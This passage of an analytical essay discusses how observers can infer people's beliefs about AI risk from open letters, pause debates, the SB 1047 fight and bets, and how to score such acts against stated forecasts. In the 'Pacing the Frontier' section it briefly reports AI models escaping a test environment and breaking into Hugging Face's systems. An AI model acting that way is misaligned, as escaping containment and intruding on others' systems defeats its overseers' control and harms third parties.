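These percentages are the observer's confidence that the researcher puts the risk above 10%. They are not the researcher's own estimate of the risk, which could be 11% or 90%.

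A signature is stronger evidence of worry when signing could harm the signer. If signing could end a career, perhaps only 6% of the worried researchers and 1% of the others would sign, giving a likelihood ratio of 6. A signature is weaker evidence when signers gain praise or an audience.

Several signatures from one person may add little to the first. Three independent signatures, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have a combined ratio of 27 and raise an even prior to 96%. But if 30% of worried researchers and 10% of other researchers sign every letter about AI, and the rest sign none, three signatures are no more informative than one and the observer should stay at 75%.

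### What support for a pause depends on

Many letters and campaigns call for a pause in AI development, and whether someone supports one depends on more than how dangerous they think AI is. Let *p* be a person's probability of catastrophe without a pause, *e* the share of that risk they think a pause would remove, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *K* the cost of the pause. The pause is worthwhile if

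*p* × *e* × *L* > *K*, which means *p* > *K*/(*eL*).

Suppose the pause would do 1% as much harm as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks it would halve the risk should support it if they put the risk above 2%. If they think it would remove only a tenth of the risk, their threshold rises to 10%, and if they think it would remove only a fiftieth, it rises to 50%. Someone who expects a pause to hand the lead to more reckless developers may think it would increase the risk, in which case they should oppose it at any probability of catastrophe.

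The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme example of how little opposition to a ban can reveal. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, turns out to be safe and cures ageing. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it whenever

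1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

Someone who accepted this model and gave a 90% chance of doom would oppose a permanent ban, because they would support one only above 97%. If the benefit were only 20 extra years of life, that limit would fall to 33%.

Two people who agree on today's risk can take opposite sides on a one-year pause if they expect safety research to reduce that risk at different rates. Suppose both put the risk at 20%. If one expects a year of research to cut it to 15%, then under the same assumptions waiting raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,160. If the other expects it to fall only to 19%, waiting lowers life expectancy to about 1,107 years, because some people would die of other causes during the delay.

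In most of the cases Bostrom examines, the best delay is under ten years. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper abhorrent "given the present circumstances". Häggström is 58 and is among the people whose lives the model counts. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and someone who also cares about them could accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

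### What signers of three letters believed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

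Almost none of the 37 signers had much hope the pause would happen, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". One signer had not read the whole letter. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted the attention of regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast.

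A survey of signers directly measures the share who hold a belief, which an observer would otherwise have to calculate from a likelihood ratio. If the 37 were typical, an observer who knew only that someone had signed should have thought that person probably didn't share the apocalyptic fears. They may not have been typical, since Struckman and Kupiec approached early signers and about three-quarters of their emails got no reply. The survey also doesn't show how many signers put the risk of extinction as high as 10%, because a person can do that without expecting extinction to happen.

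James Koppel, one of the signers who did fear extinction, told Struckman and Kupiec that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build powerful AI. By that standard, a person's support for a halt implies only that they put the chance of extinction at 1% or higher.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025) lists AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders among the signers. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures from people of "many backgrounds and beliefs". The statement's introduction, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*,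 lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction, and anyone with one of those concerns had a reason to sign. The conditions for lifting the ban also make the statement easy to support for people who think the risk is low, since someone who expects superintelligence to be safe may still want scientists to agree on that first.

#### Pacing the Frontier

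On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research if that becomes necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

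The signers wanted the option of slowing AI development later, rather than an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

One user of a code-sharing site, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared, with 1,134 signatures and 70 public comments. The comments show how many beliefs fit the same signature:

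- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, without knowing how to control it, "insane and suicidal".
- Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years, and thought the means to control it were not on track to be ready.
- Nate Kratzer, also of Meta, thought that good outcomes were the most likely but that the risk of catastrophe deserved serious attention.
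- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think that AI was yet advancing dangerously fast.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather have a well-researched plan than an improvised one.

Only about 6% of the signers left a comment, so we can't tell from the comments how common each view was.

The organisers got this breadth of support through careful wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praises the statement for asking only for preparations and for not spelling out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, complained that its phrase about "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees and says the ambiguity was deliberate. The vaguer wording probably made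 the statement more useful politically, but it made each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believed. For instance, if 30% of the most worried employees and 25% of the others would sign such a statement, a signature has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

Signing rates differed widely between companies. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided signatures by LinkedIn staff numbers and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google's AI staff. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI, but its chief executive had also signed, which presumably made signing easier for its staff. OpenAI endorsed the statement too, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". More than 90% of the staff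 at each company had not signed, so a missing name is hardly evidence.

Sceptics suspected the signers of exaggerating their products' power or of wanting regulations that would protect their employers from competition. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, rejected this in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He also suspected that some people attributed ulterior motives to the signers because they would find it disturbing if the signers meant what they wrote. His account is good evidence about himself and his colleagues, but his guess about the sceptics has the same weakness as their guess about him. Both infer a hidden motive from a public statement that has simpler explanations.

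### Silence and insincere support

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people choosing a public position weigh its effects on policy and on their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking their mind. One person rarely changes a policy, so the choice usually depends on reputation and self-expression. A researcher who is sure that AI is dangerous may therefore keep quiet to avoid annoying colleagues, while one who doubts it may sign a letter warning of the danger because colleagues are signing.

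For this reason, public opinion is a poor measure of private opinion and can change suddenly. Kuran used a model of this kind to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Imagine ten researchers who all privately want AI development to slow down. One will say so alone, two will speak up once two others have, and the remaining seven need to see three, four and so on up to nine others do so. Only the first researcher speaks, and an observer might conclude that the other nine are content.

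Now suppose one of the two researchers who were waiting for two others to speak becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That researcher joins the first, two speakers are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have spoken. Nobody's view of AI has changed, but an observer who counts public statements would report that support for a slowdown had risen from 10% to 100%.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed "Pacing the Frontier" partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google, who also signed, wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs could see that the others also wanted to slow down. The number of signatures may therefore partly reflect people's confidence that others would sign too. The Hugging Face break-in had also just given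 signers a reason to worry more. We can't tell from the count alone whether they had new fears or had become willing to express old ones.

Almost a quarter of the signatures in akrolsmir's copy, 267 of 1,134, were anonymous. Signing anonymously can't impress a manager or attract followers, so social rewards are less likely to explain those signatures. The signers presumably also saw some risk in giving their names, even at companies that supported the statement. Anonymous signatures are therefore probably better evidence of sincere concern than named ones, although they can't be used to find out what a particular person believes.

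### Accepting one claim and doubting another

People also reveal something about their beliefs through the evidence they demand. Suppose someone hears equally strong evidence for two claims, accepts one and asks for more evidence about the other. If they apply the same standard to both, they must have thought the accepted claim more probable before hearing the evidence.

By Bayes' rule, the odds a person gives to a claim after seeing evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by the evidence's likelihood ratio. If someone accepts claims once they are 80% sure, their threshold is odds of 4 to 1. If they then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 for each of two claims, and accept one but doubt the other, they must have started with odds above 4 to 9 (a probability of about 31%) for the first claim and below that for the second.

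An observer who knows neither the person's standard nor how strong they found the evidence can't calculate that 31%. If the person gave the evidence a ratio of 2, the dividing line would be 67%, and if they gave it a ratio of 100, the line would be about 4%. The observer can infer which of the two earlier beliefs was higher, but not how high either was.

Mackenzie studies what an observer can learn from a ranking of events by how strongly a new clue supports them. The ranking reveals the direction in which a person's beliefs moved, but not where they started or how far they went. In one example, a bettor gives an archery champion a 77% chance of hitting the bullseye, and the market prices match the bettor's beliefs. The bettor then starts to favour tickets that pay if the arrow misses. A friend may have leaked a recording of the miss, so that the bettor now gives the bullseye no chance, or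 the bettor may have seen that the champion is drunk and now gives it 25%. The bettor would rank the tickets in the same order in both cases. An observer who assumed that the clue must be something the market sells tickets on would guess that the clue was the miss, and would be wrong if the bettor had only seen that the champion was drunk.

Similarly, someone who found the Hugging Face break-in alarming has revealed that their estimate of the danger went up, but it could have risen from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%.

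#### Wishes can look like prior beliefs

People may also scrutinise evidence unevenly because of what they want to be true. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The students with the bad result took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things that might have spoiled it, such as irregularities in their recent habits.

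A student who feels well has some reason to doubt a diagnosis, so different prior beliefs could partly explain this. That explanation fits another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments less easily. Participants had to choose the more intelligent of two students, and expected to work with the one they chose. When one student was unpleasant, they needed less evidence to conclude that he was the less intelligent than to conclude that he was the more intelligent.

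Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found the same tendency in politics. They asked participants to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action as fairly as they could, but the participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections, and when they could choose what to read, they tended to choose sources that agreed with them. The bias was greatest among people with strong opinions and people who knew a lot about politics. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee that someone applies the same standard to both sides of an argument about AI.

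An executive who demands overwhelming evidence of danger but accepts a rough projection of profits may think danger is improbable, or may dislike the idea of it. Anyone inferring beliefs from selective objections has to consider what the person stands to gain as well as what they find plausible.

#### Evidence for short and long timelines

People who debate AI timelines have long disputed who has to supply the evidence. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, writes that sceptics once had good reason to dismiss forecasts of human-level AI as speculation. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast compared the computing used to train AI with estimates of the computing done by the human brain. Its median date for when training transformative AI would become feasible was around 2052, but its dates varied by decades depending on the choice of biological comparison.

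Schubert argues that the evidence has since become much more direct. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. It estimated that this length was doubling every three months. Customers' spending on AI was also growing rapidly. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so Schubert puts the burden of proof on people who predict that it will.

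A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that nobody should extend a trend without explaining what causes it and why the cause will last. Rising revenue could also come from an investment bubble, or from narrow AI products that are useful but will never lead to human-level AI. The demand is reasonable, but long timelines need a causal explanation too, because predicting that rapid growth will stop is also a claim about causes. AI capabilities have advanced quickly since Schubert wrote in May, which makes very long timelines harder to defend.

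If a sceptic asked for measured trends instead of theory, and then asked for theory once the trends arrived, the sceptic may have considered short timelines improbable all along, or may have objected to the original theory because it was a bad one. Schubert also applies different standards to different evidence. He generally likes expert surveys, but he gives little weight to one in which economists expected only 3.5% annual growth by 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly until 2030. He says they had probably not thought much about the question. He may be right, but an observer can't tell from this choice whether he discounted the survey for that reason or because he already believed that AI would transform the economy.

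### Speculative catastrophe and real liability in California

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes, including mass casualties and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. Developers, investors and trade groups fought it. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024) named Casado, a venture capitalist, as one of its most forceful opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

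In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), eight groups called the catastrophes "theoretical" because nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties. They described the damage the bill would do to California's economy as "all too real". The Chamber of Progress, one of the eight, had complained in April that the certification rules would force developers into "speculative fiction" (Chamber of Progress, 2024). Other opponents stressed the legal risks to developers. The National Venture Capital Association warned in an August letter of possible imprisonment, heavy fines and "significant liability risks" if people misused a model (NVCA, 2024).

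Developers who say a catastrophe is almost impossible seem to contradict themselves if they object to liability for one, because a developer who sincerely believed that should expect to pay almost nothing. The main premise of this argument comes from a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. The commentary favoured strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful, on the grounds that they would pay only for the harm and risk they create.

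However, a developer could lose money under SB 1047 without any catastrophe. The expected cost of the bill to a developer was roughly

*C* + *qF* + *pD*,

where *C* is the cost of complying, *q* is the chance of a penalty when no catastrophe has happened, *F* is the size of that penalty, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe for which the developer is liable, and *D* is the damages. Only the last term depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its AI is.

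The fines that the venture capitalists objected to could reach 10% of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. Suppose a developer spent $100 million on a model, would have to spend $2 million to comply, and sees a 5% chance of a $10 million fine. Its compliance cost and expected fine total $2.5 million. If it also sees a one-in-a-million chance of having to pay for a $500 million catastrophe, that adds $500 to the expected cost. This developer could oppose the bill because of its cost and still sincerely call catastrophe speculative.

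An opponent who objected only to the damages would be in a weaker position. For expected damages to matter as much as $2 million of compliance costs, *p* would have to be 0.4%, which is hard to call theoretical when the harm could include mass casualties. Risk aversion could lower that figure, since a company might fear one ruinous judgment more than a long series of small costs.

In August the legislature amended the bill to remove the state attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. That reduced *q*, so later complaints about liability depended more on the chance of a catastrophe. In September the venture capitalists still listed "significant liability risks", alongside compliance costs and uncertainty, which they thought would harm "the entire AI ecosystem"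 (NVCA 2024). Lawfare pointed out that the bill made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it set out. A developer that took them would face the compliance cost whether or not it caused harm.

Commentators disagreed about how widely those costs would have fallen. A letter on the R Street Institute's website predicted that compliance would be expensive for many AI companies and might discourage new ones. An article in The Nation (2024) replied that the bill covered very few developers.

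Some fears came from misunderstanding the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a group of startups claimed developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", which the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called "categorically false". The R Street letter objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. Brookings noted that an earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance", which the text expressly distinguished from practical certainty. Someone who misread the bill this way could fear liability while thinking catastrophe very unlikely, because they would expect punishment for much smaller failures.

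#### Were the two claims equally well supported?

The bill's opponents demanded past examples of catastrophe but predicted economic damage from a law that had never taken effect. By the argument about priors, this would show that they had always considered economic damage more likely, but only if the evidence for both claims were equally strong. It wasn't, because companies have long experience of the costs of regulation and nobody had any experience of an AI catastrophe, so even a person with no prior leaning could have asked for more evidence about catastrophe.

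Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, criticised the bill in a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published. She objected that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" over problems she considered demonstrable, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Her objection suggests that she thought catastrophe less likely than those harms, or that she preferred to regulate problems that already existed.

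Supporters of the bill also treated predicted harms selectively. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo took seriously the possibility of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, but predicted that the feared damage to AI progress would "fail to materialize" (The Nation, 2024). The bill was vetoed, so his prediction could not be tested.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, tried to infer the beliefs of opponents whose objections would apply to any AI regulation. He concluded that they must either reject the idea that building AI with humanlike intelligence is risky, or be such committed libertarians that they would oppose government intervention even to save the planet. He was right to leave both explanations open, since the objection alone doesn't show whether it comes from a person's beliefs or their values. But someone who thinks regulators would make the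 danger worse fits neither description, since that person could believe in the risk and want the government to prevent it if it could. Aaronson dealt separately with Altman's objection that AI regulation should be federal, which is compatible with almost any view of the risk.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics often use inconsistencies like these to accuse people of hypocrisy. They ask why someone who predicts doom still pays into a pension, or why someone who calls catastrophe a fantasy is so afraid of being sued for one. If an observer has correctly estimated what the person stands to gain and lose, an inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but not which belief is false.

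A developer might say that its model has less than a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, but oppose a liability law in a way that makes sense only if the chance is above 0.4%. The developer may be hiding a real fear, or it may sincerely think the chance is tiny and be wrong to worry about the law. It may not have considered the two questions together, like the players whose stated beliefs didn't match their moves. The observer may also have missed a cost, such as the legal fees for defending a groundless claim. The developer's other actions could help to decide between these explanations. For example, a hidden fear becomes more likely if the developer quietly pays a high price for insurance against catastrophic claims.

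Inconsistent claims are even harder to interpret when they come from a coalition. The eight groups that signed the letter against SB 1047 included the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*. One member of a coalition might think catastrophe is a fantasy and not care about liability, while another fears liability because it takes catastrophe seriously. If each added its own argument to a joint letter, the letter would contain two claims that don't fit together, even though no member believes both.

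Hypocrisy also does not make a claim false. A letter warning that AI is dangerous may be right even if a researcher who signed it privately doubts the danger and signed only to please colleagues.

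## How to score an act against a stated forecast

Whether people act on their stated beliefs doesn't determine whether those beliefs are accurate. To find out whose belief was more accurate, an observer has to compare each belief with what happened. An act implies only that a belief was above or below a threshold, so the fair way to compare it with a stated forecast is to ask what the forecaster would have done if offered the same choice.

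### The loss at one threshold

In hindsight, the homeowner who could buy $20,000 of flood cover for $300 can regret the decision in two ways. Buying the policy in a year without a flood wastes $300. Going without it in a year with a flood forfeits $19,700, the payout minus the premium. As shares of the payout, these losses are 0.015 and 0.985. For any act with a threshold probability of *c* = *C/B*, the losses are:

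| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 0 | *c* |
| Person does not act | 1 − *c* | 0 |

This loss is the threshold score, and lower is better. Buying the policy scores zero in a year with a flood, even though the premium cost money, because no other decision would have turned out better.

A person who believes the probability is *p* should expect a loss of (1 − *p*)*c* from acting and *p*(1 − *c*) from not acting. Acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when *p* is greater than *c*, so people do best under this score by acting on what they believe. But the score is not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold *c*. At a threshold of 20%, forecasts of 1% and 19% always get the same score.

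To score a stated forecast this way, the observer assumes that the forecaster would act if the forecast were above *c* and do nothing otherwise. Suppose there are ten events, each with a threshold *c* of 20%. One person acts every time. Another only states a forecast of 10% for each event, so the observer assumes that this person would never have acted.

| Events that happen, out of ten | Total loss of the person who always acts | Total loss of the person who states 10% |
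|---|---|---|
| One | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Two | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Three | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |

The forecaster and the person who acts tie when the events happen 20% of the time, which is the threshold. The forecaster wins if the events are rarer than that, and the person who acts wins if they are more common.

Meteorologists face the same problem when they grade storm warnings, which are acts rather than probabilities. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) proposes scoring warnings at a fixed probability threshold. In its example, forecasters should warn of heavy rain when its probability is above 25%, so a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm. The paper applies this method to two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. An automated system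 and the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, had almost the same average loss, but most of the automated system's loss came from missed rain, while about half of the official forecasts' loss came from false alarms. Two people with the same score for their acts on AI could differ in the same way, so an observer should report the two kinds of error separately.

### From one threshold to the Brier score

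A stated forecast determines what the forecaster would do at every threshold, not just one. Suppose someone forecasts *q* and the event happens. They would have failed to act at every threshold from *q* up to 1, losing 1 − *c* each time. Averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, the loss is

∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *q*)²/2.

If the event does not happen, they would have acted needlessly at every threshold below *q*, and the average loss is

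∫ from 0 to *q* of *c* d*c* = *q*²/2.

Doubling these average losses gives (1 − *q*)² and *q*², the two possible Brier scores. For a forecast of 70%, the average losses are 0.045 and 0.245, and the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.49. An act therefore gives only one part of the score that can be calculated in full from a stated forecast.

Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) gives a practical interpretation of the doubling. A ticket pays $2 if an event happens, and its price is drawn at random between $0 and $2. Someone who buys whenever the price is below $2 times their forecast probability will earn less on average than someone who knows the outcome, and the difference in dollars is their Brier score.

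The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) proved that other proper scores are also averages of threshold losses, with different weights. The log score weights each threshold by 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)], which is about 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Levinstein thinks the extra weight near zero suits the risk of a house fire, since someone who puts it at 1% will pay far more for insurance than someone who puts it at 0.01%. But he would treat one in a million and one in ten million as the same for practical purposes, so he does not think the log score fits perfectly either.

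### What Brier score could the person who acted have earned?

Someone who acts at a threshold of 20% could hold any belief from 20% to 100%. Their possible Brier scores therefore cover a range:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts at a 20% threshold | 0 to 0.64 | 0.04 to 1 |
| Person declines at a 20% threshold | 0.64 to 1 | 0 to 0.04 |

If the event does not happen, anyone who declined would have received a very good Brier score for their belief, whether they thought the event was impossible or gave it a 19% chance.

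In the ten-event example, suppose the person who always acts holds the same belief each time. If one event happens, their mean Brier score is between 0.10 and 0.90, and the forecaster, who stated 10%, scores 0.09. The forecaster then does better on the Brier score too, whatever the other person believed. If three events happen, the forecaster scores 0.25 and the other person scores between 0.21 and 0.70. In that case, the person who acted made better decisions at the 20% threshold, but their belief may have had a much worse Brier score.

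An observer could estimate the Brier score itself from enough acts at varied thresholds. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, prove that one yes-or-no answer per event is enough if the thresholds are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Doubling the average loss then gives an unbiased estimate. They use this to evaluate language models whose probabilities users can't see. The user adds a fixed amount to the model's internal score for one answer. This amount is chosen so that the model gives that answer only if the answer's original probability was above the threshold.

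The estimate is noisier than a score calculated from stated probabilities. The added variance is at most 1/3 divided by the number of events, so the added standard deviation could be as high as 0.18 for ten events and 0.06 for a hundred. The log score is much harder to estimate. If a forecaster gave an event a 1% chance and it happens, that one answer adds a variance of about 78.

Public figures choose many of their own acts, so the thresholds they face are not random. An observer might find five signatures with low thresholds and one bet with a high one. Their average threshold loss can fairly be compared with that of a forecaster judged on the same events and thresholds, but doubling it does not give their Brier score. Comparing two people who acted at different thresholds would also be unfair. Taking a precaution with a 1% threshold adds a loss of only 0.01 if the event doesn't occur,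 so a person could do it 50 times in vain and lose less than someone who declined once and was wrong.

### Comparing forecasts at every threshold

A *Murphy diagram* plots a forecaster's average threshold loss against the threshold, from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is half the forecaster's Brier score. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named the diagram after Murphy, who drew similar ones for weather forecasts in 1977.

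For the person who stated 10% for ten events, one of which happened, the curve rises from zero to 0.09 at a threshold of 10%, then falls steadily to zero at 100%. The area under it is 0.045, half of their Brier score of 0.09. The person who always acted appears as a single point at a threshold of 20% and a height of 0.18. The forecaster's curve is at 0.08 at that threshold. We could add more points if we learned what the person who always acted would have done at other thresholds.

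When one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. But curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues plotted ten imaginary forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events. One had the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each had the lowest loss at some thresholds, one of them between 2% and 4%. A single act could therefore make a forecaster look much better or worse than they generally are.

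In real forecasts of American recessions over 186 quarters, professional forecasters had a lower average loss at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates, although the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. The professionals could see news from the current quarter, which the model lacked.

#### When the threshold is uncertain

An observer rarely knows the exact threshold for an act related to AI, but can calculate the losses across the plausible range. Suppose the threshold in the ten-event example could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. If one event happens, the person who stated 10% does at least as well as the person who always acts, whatever the threshold in that range. If three happen, the person who always acts does at least as well throughout the range. If two happen, the observer should not declare a winner, because the person who always acts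 has a loss of 0.8 against the other's 1.8 at a threshold of 10%, but 2.4 against 1.4 at 30%.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, average the loss over the plausible range of thresholds instead. They tested this on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they offer her a preventive drug, with common thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model had a much worse Brier score than the others, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but the lowest average loss within that range. The choice of range can reverse a ranking, so anyone who favours a particular model has an incentive to choose the range after seeing the results.

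### Scoring by money

A bettor's profits can also serve as a score if the size of each bet reflects the strength of the belief behind it. The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for sizing bets to maximise the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth, which was one of the goals that Pal and colleagues gave their language models. If a ticket that pays $1 when an event happens costs *m* dollars, a bettor who gives the event a higher probability, *p*, should spend (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on tickets.

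At a belief of 70% and a price of 60 cents, the rule tells a bettor with $100 to spend $25. If the event happens, they end up with $116.67, which is $100 × 0.70/0.60. If it does not, they have $75 left, which is $100 × 0.30/0.40. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that this pattern is general. Each bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by their own probability for what happened, divided by the market's probability for it. Taking logarithms gives

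ln(wealth after/wealth before) = ln(bettor's probability) − ln(market's probability).

The right-hand side is the difference between the bettor's log score and the market's. It is 0.154 if the event happens and −0.288 if it does not. These differences add up over successive bets, so a Kelly bettor who has doubled their money has beaten the market's total log score by ln 2, or 0.69. If everyone in a market bets this way, someone who starts with 1% of the money can beat the market by at most ln 100, or 4.6, because at that point they would have all the money.

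Out of caution, many bettors stake a fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the recommended amount is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount for a belief halfway between the bettor's own and the market's. In the example, the cautious bettor would spend $12.50, and their profit would measure the accuracy of a 65% forecast rather than the 70% they believe.

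The method is unsuitable for most public bets on AI. If a millionaire spent $100 on tickets at 60 cents, the formula would imply a belief of 60.004%, though the millionaire probably just wanted to make a small bet. The method could work better for a professional trader whose whole portfolio is visible, as long as the trader does size bets by the formula.

### Choosing the threshold before seeing the result

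The observer's choice of threshold can change who wins under the threshold score. Colbourn's bet with Grilo had a threshold of about 40% if publicity was worth nothing to Colbourn, and about 10% if it was worth €5,000. If the world survives, Colbourn's loss is 0.4 with the first threshold and 0.1 with the second, so a critic could choose the first and a friend the second.

Analysts should write down the event, the deadline, the threshold and what counts as acting before anyone knows the outcome. Taggart and colleagues criticise several popular measures of warning accuracy because forecasters cannot know the penalty for a mistake in advance. Ehm and colleagues recommend disclosing the scoring method whenever forecasters receive a reward, as organisers of data-science competitions already do.

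Several people should estimate the threshold independently, without knowing the outcome, the person's name or any forecast the person has stated. They need a description of the act, the alternatives, and what the person could have known at the time about the possible gains and losses. Blinding is especially important for old acts, because it is too late to choose a threshold before the outcome. It will sometimes fail, because estimators may recognise the person from a description of a famous bet or open letter.

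Agreement between these coders shows that the instructions were clear, but it does not make the act stronger evidence. Suppose two coders each conclude that there is an 80% chance an executive thought the risk was above the threshold. Multiplying their odds would give 94%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that multiplying odds is correct when two people have independent evidence and started from even odds. These coders both read about the same act, so the combined figure should stay at 80%.

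When coders disagree about the threshold, the analyst should report the lowest and highest losses that their estimates imply, and the lowest and highest possible Brier scores. The Brier score works well for a single probability, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) cites a proof that no score for a range of probabilities can have all the properties we would want. Any such score either gives some people a reason to misreport their range or scores some ranges worse than a more precise forecast whatever happens.

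#### Counting the acts people did not take

Observers notice signatures, bets and resignations more readily than refusals. Suppose a person has ten chances to take a precaution with a 20% threshold. They take four, and the event happens on one of those occasions, so they lose 0.6. They decline the other six, and the event happens on two of them, so they lose another 1.6, for a total of 2.2. Someone who stated 30% every time would have taken all ten precautions and lost 1.4 in total. An observer who counts only the four occasions when the person took the precaution would conclude that both lost 0.6.

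An analyst should first list the opportunities to act and then find out who took them. For example, the list could include every open letter on AI that organisers sent to a company's staff in one year. A missing signature should count as declining only if the person saw the letter and was free to sign it. The same rule should apply to stated forecasts, since forecasters can improve their average scores by skipping difficult questions.

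#### Acts that change the outcome

Levinstein assumes that a person's act does not affect whether the event happens. That is true of buying flood insurance, but a pause in AI development might prevent a catastrophe. If it did, the pause would count as a false alarm under the threshold score, so its supporters would get a penalty of *c* and its opponents would score zero.

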